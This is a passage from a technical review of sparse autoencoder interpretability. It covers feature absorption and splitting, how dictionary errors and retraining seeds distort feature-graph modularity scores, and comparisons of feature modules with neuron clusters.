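Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that a general feature can persist but fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" always involves both. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. One feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same vector equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

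Chanin and colleagues first produced feature absorption in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature fired only alongside a more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was active.

They then found the effect in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 3 fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can give the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's spelling than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

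To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words where none of the main features for the first letter fired, even though a simple classifier trained on the model's activations identified the letter correctly. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest and its direction partly matched the classifier's. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several features absorb the letter together or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also covers only first letters, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects features for places, topics or grammar.

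The word "absorption" can also refer to the opposite effect, in which a general feature replaces specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this saves cost. In their model, k related concepts are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus its own direction of length α. If every active feature costs λ, representing each concept separately costs λk and leaves no error. A single shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is at least as cheap if

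$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.28 for ten. With one active concept, the shared feature never has an advantage. Above the threshold, a family that might have formed a module becomes a single node.

SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a parent direction raised the model's score for the parent category, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. The experiment therefore supports a role for the family as a whole, but not a distinct role for the parent feature.

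### What happens to each kind of edge

Suppose a feature that fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens splits into two features that fire on 50 tokens each and never together. Their Jaccard similarity is 0 and their phi coefficient is about −0.005, so a graph of token co-activation has no edge between them. They may still have almost the same effect on the output, as the base64 features do, in which case a graph based on effects would join them.

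The halves of a split feature may still end up in one co-activation module if they fire alongside the same features. This is likely if the split follows a detail, such as letters versus digits. If it follows subject matter, as with "the" in mathematics and "the" in machine learning, each half fires alongside different features and may join a different module.

Absorption removes co-activation between a general feature and the specific feature that belongs under it. In the earlier example, a broad feature fired on 1,000 tokens, including all 10 on which a narrow feature fired, and phi was 0.09. If the narrow feature absorbs the broad one's role on those 10 tokens, phi falls to −0.01. The one-sided measure, which is the share of the narrow feature's tokens on which the broad feature is also active, falls from 100% to zero, making the two features look unrelated.

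| Edge measure | Two halves of a split feature | General feature and the one that absorbs its role |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation by token | No edge | No edge, or a weaker one if absorption is partial |
| Co-activation by passage | Edge if both halves occur in the same texts | Edge if the general feature fires on nearby words |
| Jacobian | Both may influence the same outputs, but on different tokens | The specific feature takes over the general one's influence on its own tokens |
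| Attribution graph | Only the half that fires appears at a given token | The specific feature appears in place of the general one |
| Similarity of direct effects | High if both promote the same tokens | May be low, because the specific feature also has effects of its own |

Virtual weights can miss the relation too. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but its activation on "short" is about five times the main feature's usual activation, so the two contribute about equally. A graph of virtual weights leaves out activations, so it would make the connection look five times too weak.

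Splitting and absorption also affect ablation tests. If a module for first letters contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature, removing the module will leave the model able to spell "short". The analyst may conclude that the model has a backup mechanism, when the module is just missing a feature.

### How splitting can raise the modularity score

For the two triangles joined by one edge, Q was 0.357. Now suppose that a larger dictionary takes one feature in each triangle that is not on the joining edge and splits it into two copies. Each copy keeps the edges to the triangle's other two features. The copies never fire together, so no edge connects them.

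Each group now has five internal edges instead of three, and the whole graph has 11 instead of seven. Each group has a total degree of 11, which is half of 22, so

$$Q = 2 \times \left( \frac{5}{11} - \left( \frac{11}{22} \right)^2 \right) \approx 0.409 .$$

The score has risen by 0.05 even though the model is the same. It would be 0.457 with five copies in each triangle, and would approach 0.5 with more copies.

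The increase in Q depends on how the analyst weights the edges. If the weights are counts of shared tokens or Jacobians averaged over all tokens, each half of the split feature gets half the original weight and Q stays at 0.357. If the analyst averages the Jacobian only over tokens where both features fire, each half can keep the full weight, and Q rises to 0.409. If the weights are phi coefficients, each half of a rare feature keeps about 71% of the original phi with its neighbours, and Q rises to about 0.384.

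Splitting can also lower Q. If one of the two features on the joining edge splits and both copies keep all their edges, two edges join the groups and Q falls to 0.28. A comparison of Q between two dictionaries therefore reflects which features split. Comparing the graph with randomly rewired versions doesn't correct for this. Copies share their neighbours in the real graph but usually not in the rewired ones, so the copies alone can give the real graph a higher Q.

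### Days of the week on a circle

Some groups of similar features may be parts of a single multidimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

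An SAE represents a circle with many directions, each covering a small part of it. Two directions would be enough to describe every point on the circle, but both would often have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Engels and colleagues recover the whole object in three steps.

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, drop pairs below a threshold, and take the connected components as clusters. They also used spectral clustering.
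2. Rebuild the model's activations using only the features in one cluster.
3. Examine the rebuilt points for a shape such as a circle, by eye or with two numerical tests.

Suppose the dictionary has one direction for each day of the week, and each direction is the sum of a component shared by all seven and an equally long component pointing to that day's place on the circle. The cosine similarity is then 0.81 for neighbouring days, 0.39 for days two apart and 0.05 for days three apart. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the links between neighbouring days, which join the seven features in a ring, so they form one connected component. The method can therefore group Monday with Thursday even though their directions are almost perpendicular.

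The numerical tests check whether the cluster breaks down into simpler features. The first looks for a rotation that makes the coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The second measures how often the points lie close to zero along some line, as many do when the cluster is a mixture of features that are active at different times. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as a possible example of a mixture. The days-of-the-week cluster broke down less readily than typical clusters on both tests.

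When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B added days or months, interventions on the circles that represent them gave evidence that the models compute with the circle itself. For this task, the features for the seven days of the week are better treated as one node with two coordinates than as a module. A module for adding days would contain this node and whatever represents the number of days to add and the answer. A cluster of dog breed features would make more sense as separate nodes, and the analyst could then ask whether they form a module.

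Other edge measures could easily miss the circle of day features, because features for different days rarely fire on the same token and each may promote a different answer. Clustering by direction groups these features, but it also groups near-copies of a split feature. A tight cluster of directions is therefore a reason to run the tests, but it is not yet evidence of a module.

### Comparing sizes and merging copies

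One remedy is to check which features of a larger dictionary already have a counterpart in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues added features from one GPT-2 dictionary to a second one half as large. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the feature carried new information, and if the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing. Features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

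They then linked features across the two dictionaries if their similarity was above the threshold. Each connected set is a family whose members in one dictionary can replace those in the other. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore lack some features altogether, so an analyst can't simply choose the smallest one to avoid splitting.

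To apply this to a module, the analyst finds each member's family. If a module of 12 features corresponds to a single feature in the smaller dictionary, it is probably one split feature. If its members belong to several families, splitting alone doesn't explain the module. This could also help explain why Clarke's co-occurrence clusters became smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries by their features' activations. They took the cosine similarity between two features' activations on the tokens where the first fires, repeated this for the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. This measure can link a broad feature to a narrow one that fires on only a small fraction of the broad feature's tokens.

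Merging near-copies within one dictionary removes the inflation of Q. If the copies point in nearly the same direction and never fire together, the analyst can sum their activations and recalculate the edges. In the two-triangle example, this restores the original graph and its Q of 0.357.

The right threshold for merging depends on the dictionary. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Merging is also wrong for features arranged in a circle, such as those for the days of the week, because one summed activation can't show which day it is. Nor does it repair absorption, because a feature like the one for "short" is too different from the general feature to count as a copy.

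### SAEs trained on SAE directions

Leask and colleagues also broke features into parts by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE represents each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-features. A feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-features that include scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E.

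GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time when given descriptions of the feature's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine features that small ones keep separate.

Meta-features let an analyst form overlapping groups. For example, the Einstein feature can belong with scientists and also with German names. Meta-features might also reveal absorption, if the features for "short" and "starts with S" share one. But a shared meta-feature is weak evidence of a module. Einstein would also be grouped with every other word that begins with E, and the feature for the Android operating system has a meta-feature for Californian cities. The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so it leaves out much of what distinguishes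 one feature from another.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the training so that general features have less reason to develop gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several sizes m and require the first m features to rebuild the activations on their own:

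$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. They also add a small term that prevents features from falling permanently silent.

One example comes from a model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has a feature of its own. In a nested dictionary, the early features have to represent "Lily" without using the later, more specific feature, so the feature for female words keeps firing on the name.

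On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 65,536 features was trained with four smaller dictionaries nested inside it. With about 40 features active per token, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also include a Matryoshka loss, which trains this kind of nested dictionary.

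Restoring the missing edges creates a new problem. A general feature that fires with all its specific versions becomes a hub, and a clustering algorithm may group them all together. That group would correspond to a category, such as female words. Its features all belong to one layer, so the edges between them don't represent steps in a computation.

Nested training also leaves a weaker form of absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of SAE trained on the activations of image models. It found that even when a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. This lowers the Pearson correlation but doesn't affect phi. It is uncertain how well the numbers carry over from images to text.

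### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific features. The small SAE runs only when the general feature is active, and only one of its features can fire at a time. A general feature for marriage, for example, has specific ones for divorce and engagement.

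On Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced absorption, improved reconstruction, and used fewer duplicate features for different languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features on the last token of a sentence with the eight strongest for its translation. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 features appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

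Grandien and colleagues found that, on image data, the same design's specific features were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Their results could be less positive than Muchane and colleagues' because of the data, or because Muchane and colleagues judged the hierarchy itself mainly by examples.

It is also hard to tell whether two features are parent and child. The usual test is whether the parent is active whenever the child is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that a feature with no clear meaning passed this test with many others because it fired on 20% of tokens. They also found that a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", though it fired only weakly on those words.

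The Tree SAE paper adds a test of direction. It trains a classifier to detect when the child feature is active, takes the classifier's direction as the child's true concept, and measures how well the parent's and child's decoder directions each match it. The score is the lower of the two matches. The political feature scored low when paired with the time feature, while two features that were actually about time scored high. Tree SAE training includes both this requirement and the earlier one, and children can change parents during training.

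In both of these designs, a child can fire only when its parent does. The architecture therefore produces strong co-activation within a family, and a high Q from those edges is not evidence that the model itself is modular. Matching Pursuit SAEs, the subject of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), can have the opposite effect. They pick features one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. This reduces co-activation between similar features so much that Grandien and colleagues got an empty graph from one of the image models.

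### How to check a published module

If the dictionary is public, a reader can start by comparing the decoder directions of a module's features, which requires no text or model activations. Features whose directions have high cosine similarity may be copies of one feature or pieces of a circular representation. The reader can merge the likely copies, recalculate the edges if the activations are available, and check whether Q and the module's boundaries stay about the same. If merging shrinks a module to one or two nodes, the module was mostly a result of feature splitting.

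Absorption is harder to see because the evidence is a feature missing from the module. One way to look for it is to take the module's label literally and list the cases it should cover. For a module about female names, one can run many names through the dictionary and note where the general feature does not fire. If a more specific feature fires on each of these names, ablating it can test whether the model also loses the general information. Wang-style controls with random groups won't reveal such gaps, since they test only the features already in the module.

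Grandien and colleagues offer measures of absorption for modules presented as a hierarchy, and these need only activations. One is how often the parent is active when the child is, which falls when absorption is complete. Another is the correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, which reveals the weaker form of absorption. The first measure can look better than it should if researchers also used it to choose the edges, because every child that had fully absorbed its parent's role would already be missing from the graph.

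## How dictionary errors and retraining change the modules

A dictionary can also distort modules by leaving out whatever the model computes with the reconstruction error. No feature represents that computation, so no module can include it. Another problem is that retraining the dictionary from a different random start changes the features from which the modules are built.

### What the error contains

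Leaving the error out of a feature graph may lose a lot of information, because much of the error is predictable rather than random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear functions of the model's activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation itself, so the predictability is not fully explained by reconstructions tending to be slightly too small.

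A larger dictionary removes only part of the error. Large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error, meaning the part that was not linearly predictable, stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features was similar. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn. Both parts matter, because each raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

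Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found that an SAE's features help predict its reconstruction error. In the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a second network that took those features as input reduced the error by 23%. Linear combinations of the features made up about 95% of the correction, and a better-fitted decoder could have supplied that part. The result is therefore weak evidence that the error consists of interactions between features.

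Inserting the SAE's output into the model also changed the model's predictions about three times as much, measured by KL divergence, as random error of the same size. However, Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which this excess disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. The SAE's error seems to resemble the model's ordinary activity, which is a reason to expect that some of the error connects features.

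### How much influence starts at error nodes

In an attribution graph, error nodes represent this missing activity. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much these nodes matter with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and prompt tokens, weighted toward influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt tokens instead of starting at an error node.

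For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and the graph from single-layer transcoders had 0.78. Their replacement scores differed much more, at 0.61 and 0.37, so error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence in the cross-layer graph and 63% in the single-layer graph.

Path length probably explains most of this gap. If features supply 78% of the input at every step, only 0.78⁴, or 37%, of the influence still traces back to the prompt after four steps. At 80% per step, 64% still traces back after two steps. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Modules that span many layers are the most exposed to this loss.

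The graphs for some prompts are much worse than these scores suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Pruning hides more of the computation. With pruned nodes counted as errors, the completeness score for one acronym prompt was 0.87 with light pruning, 0.70 with the default and 0.58 with heavier pruning.

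### A missing bridge between modules

One missing feature can cut a path in two. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. They describe it for features that amplify one another from layer to layer, but it can also separate modules.

Take again the two triangles joined by one edge, for which Q was 0.357. Suppose that the connection actually runs through a feature that the dictionary lacks. The first triangle activates the missing feature, which activates the second. Its activity ends up in an error node, and if the analyst drops error nodes, only six edges remain:

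$$Q = 2 \times \left( \frac{3}{6} - \left( \frac{6}{12} \right)^2 \right) = 0.5 .$$

The modularity score Q has risen because the dictionary is incomplete, which makes two connected modules look independent. Comparing Q with its value on rewired graphs would not reveal the mistake, because the rewired graphs lack the same edge.

Keeping the error node does little to correct Q. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so this one connects only to the second triangle, and Q is about 0.49 when the node and that triangle are grouped together. But the graph now has an edge from an unexplained source into the second module, so the analyst can see that the module may depend on something outside it.

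An analyst can recover the connection by removing the first module, letting the model recompute everything in later layers, and measuring the second module's activations. If the analyst holds the later error nodes fixed, those nodes keep supplying the second module with the same input as before, and the modules again look independent.

In Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted up to about 10% of one SAE's error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model. This could give some error nodes incoming edges, but most of the error would still have no known source.

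### A false bridge between modules

An error node can also connect unrelated groups, because it combines everything the dictionary missed at one layer and token. Suppose the error vector is (3, 3). A feature in one triangle reads only the first coordinate, and a feature in an unrelated triangle reads only the second. Both receive an input of 3 from the same node, but from different parts of the error.

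Two separate triangles have a Q of 0.5. Adding an error node with an edge of weight 1 to one corner of each triangle lowers the best Q to about 0.37. Grouping by connected components would then give a single group of seven nodes. The problem gets worse when one error node has strong edges to many groups.

The analyst should divide the graph into modules once with error nodes and once without, and look for modules that appear both times, because dropping error nodes can hide a real connection and keeping them can create a false one. The analyst should also report the replacement score for the whole graph and, for each module, the share of its incoming influence that comes from error nodes. If the edges into a module have a total absolute weight of 10 and those from error nodes account for 4, that share is 40%.

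When two modules are connected only through an error node, the analyst can compare the directions in which their features read the error. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the shared node is poor evidence of a connection. Co-activation graphs have no error nodes, so the analyst can only report how much variance the dictionary leaves unexplained on the text used to build the graph.

### Errors across layers and in ablations

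When dictionary outputs replace the activations at many layers, the errors accumulate. Each later dictionary receives input distorted by the earlier ones, which it was not trained on. If every layer preserved 95% of some signal, about 60% would remain after ten layers. The largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had average normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for their 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

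Even when the dictionary's errors are corrected for one prompt, an intervention that changes the activations can have different effects than it would in the original model. After several layers, even the size of the effect could be very different, and this problem was worse with larger dictionaries. A test of a module should therefore run in the original model and change only the layers where the module writes.

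Inserting a dictionary also changes the baseline for an ablation. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, rises to 3.3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and rises to 3.5 when the analyst also sets a module's features to zero. Removing the module would seem to add 0.5 to the loss if the analyst compared the result with the original model, but 0.3 of that increase comes from the dictionary's error and only 0.2 from removing the module. The usual SAE ablation avoids this problem because it subtracts only the module's contribution from the activations and keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

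Cross-layer transcoders need more care because one feature writes to several layers. If a change at an early layer already causes part of the change at a later one, adding the feature's contribution again at each layer can count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a range of layers. With attention frozen, however, such an experiment almost always confirms a direct edge between two features, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Checking whether the next feature along the path also changes is more informative.

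### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

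Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds on one MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A module may therefore lack a meaningful feature only because of the seed used to train the dictionary.

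Retraining reproduces a larger share of the features in smaller dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% across five retrained versions of an SAE with 15 features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features that recur are mostly those that resemble single neurons.

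Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. They compared only decoder directions, a more lenient test, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The table compares several types of SAE with 16,384 features. Stable features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable features are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

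| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features. In this comparison, the dictionaries that reconstructed activations best were also the least repeatable, so an analyst may have to accept more error to get stable features. With more training, the share of unstable features in TopK dictionaries fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

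Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, and 39% of their descriptions mention parts of words, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. An analyst could therefore build the graph from stable features alone and lose relatively little.

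Recurrence also distinguishes trained models from randomised ones, which automated interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable.

### Whether modules recur when their features do not

Knowing how often features recur after retraining is not enough to tell whether modules recur. If each of a module's ten features has an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all ten will reappear only about 6% of the time. But a module could also be stable even if none of its individual features are.

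Suppose a model uses a plane within its activation space. One dictionary covers the plane with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, and a second dictionary uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Every feature is at least 60 degrees from those in the other dictionary, so the highest cosine similarity is 0.5 and none of them match. Yet either set can reconstruct every point in the plane, so comparing the groups would identify them as the same unit.

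Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a large scale. Unstable features had different directions in different dictionaries but occupied much the same subspace. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, which is far too large for a module. The result also does not show that smaller groups within the subspace recur.

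Two related experiments give indirect evidence about the stability of modules. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses dictionaries to rank attention heads in an image model. Retraining those dictionaries with new seeds left the rankings almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.989, but the rankings were of the model's own heads rather than dictionary features. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the dictionary and changed the example prompts. The resulting edge sets had Jaccard similarities of only 0.58 to 0.77, while the steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Averaging many features can thus give a stable direction even when the graph is less stable.

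No published study appears to have trained dictionaries from different seeds, divided each one's feature graph into modules, and compared the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than single features, but this still needs testing.

### Matching modules by their effects

Comparing modules from two dictionaries requires a measure that doesn't depend on matching their members. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, developed one for single features in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removes a feature and records the change in the model's output, δ, then separately removes its counterpart from the other dictionary and records that change, δ′. The mismatch over a set of images is

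$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

A cheaper version compares what the two features add to the activations at the layer where they act. If c is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, ρ the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens and r the ratio of their activation sizes, the mismatch is

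$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

The usual direction similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient under this formula. Even with identical activations (r = ρ = 1), a similarity of 0.7 gives a mismatch of 0.6, and the similarity must reach 0.875 to reduce the mismatch to 0.25. The comparison that takes less computation gave the wrong prediction for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

The same comparison can work for modules if the analyst adds up the contributions of all the features in each module. The mismatch between the two sets of features in the plane would then be zero wherever both sets reconstruct the plane exactly. The procedure has five steps.

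1. Train a second dictionary with the same type, size and data but a different seed. Public collections may not provide one: Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.
2. Build a graph from the second dictionary and divide it with the same edge measure, algorithm and settings.
3. On new prompts, subtract each module's total contribution from the activations, leave the reconstruction error in place, and record the change in the logits.
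4. Calculate ε for every pair of modules from the two dictionaries, and pair the modules one to one so that the total mismatch is as low as possible.
5. Repeat the matching with random groups of the same size and activity, and report how many real and random groups pass.

A module in one dictionary may correspond to two in the other, so a failed match is not always evidence against the module. The analyst can also test combinations of neighbouring modules, provided the random groups get the same number of attempts.

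### A language model with known units

A module that recurs across dictionaries could still be wrong, because two dictionaries can make the same mistake. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which they could check dictionaries against known units. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, at most eight of which can be active on a token. On an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, these neurons scored 0.866, while neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605.

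Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs and transcoders on the middle layer's MLP, with as many features as the layer has neurons. For each neuron, they found the highest cosine similarity between the direction the neuron writes and any learned decoder direction, then averaged these values across neurons. The table gives the averages over three seeds, along with each dictionary's reconstruction error as a share of total variance.

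| Dictionary | SAE similarity | Transcoder similarity | SAE error | Transcoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. Transcoders did better in every setting, including those where their design differed from the design of the MLP they were copying.

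The SAE results show that low reconstruction error does not guarantee the right features. With eight active features, an SAE could have represented the MLP's output exactly by learning the neurons' own directions. Instead, it learned other directions, with an error of only 3.6%. A feature graph can therefore have the wrong nodes even when its error nodes are small. The transcoders came closer, but their average similarity of about 0.7 is still well short of exact recovery.

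Matryoshka dictionaries were the worst at recovering the neurons, even though their nested training reduces feature absorption. This may be because the neurons have no built-in hierarchy for such a dictionary to capture.

These rankings may not hold for larger models. Shi and colleagues point out that published comparisons give conflicting results on whether SAEs or transcoders reproduce a model more accurately. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but did worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Neither comparison could measure how well either method recovered the true units, because nobody knows what those are in ordinary models.

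Researchers could also test modules against groups of neurons in the small model. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to preserve about 95% of the probability of "eat". Removing them reduces the probability to about a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changes it. Of the 16 prompts, 15 had such a group of at most 50 neurons, with a median size of 12.

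Korznikov and colleagues did not divide their dictionaries into modules. To test the dictionary's effect on the modules directly, researchers could build one graph from the neurons and another from the learned features, divide both in the same way, and compare the effects of removing the resulting groups. If the neuron graph gives good modules and the feature graph does not, the dictionary is the cause. If both give poor modules, the cause is the edge measure or the method of division.

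## Whether feature modules are cleaner than neuron clusters

An analyst can also build modules from a model's own neurons. Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on a dictionary's random seed. Feature modules therefore have to be cleaner in some way to justify training a dictionary. "Cleaner" can refer to at least six measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

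| Measure | What to compare | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent descriptions | How well a group's description identifies its members | A coherent group can miss the mechanism |
| Fewer members | Units needed for the same effect | One feature may combine several neurons |
| Separation | Q or silhouette score, relative to chance | Near-copies of a feature can raise Q |
| Necessity and sufficiency | KL divergence after removing the group, or after removing everything else | Reconstruction error can supply what the group lacks |
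| Coverage | Share of new prompts on which some group passes the causal tests | Testing more groups gives more chances to pass |
| Recurrence | Whether the groups reappear with new text or a new dictionary | Neurons are fixed, but groups of neurons can still change |

Suppose three features preserve a prediction as well as 12 neurons do. The feature module is smaller. But if retraining the dictionary replaces two of the three features, while the same 12 neurons form a group in every new sample of text, the neuron cluster recurs more consistently.

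### The case for features

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can connect two unrelated modules. Take two triangles that share one corner, and let that corner be a neuron involved in both. The graph has six edges. The best division puts the shared neuron in one triangle's group and leaves the other two neurons as a pair, so

$$Q = \frac{3}{6} - \left(\frac{8}{12}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{6} - \left(\frac{4}{12}\right)^2 \approx 0.11 .$$

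If a dictionary replaces the neuron with two features, one for each meaning, the triangles separate and Q rises to 0.5. This increase reflects a better description of the model. Near-copies from feature splitting also raise Q, but they don't improve the description.

Earlier results partly support this argument. In Li and Subramani's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had about a tenth as many members as neuron circuits and were somewhat more consistent across prompts, but they were no more specific to their tasks.

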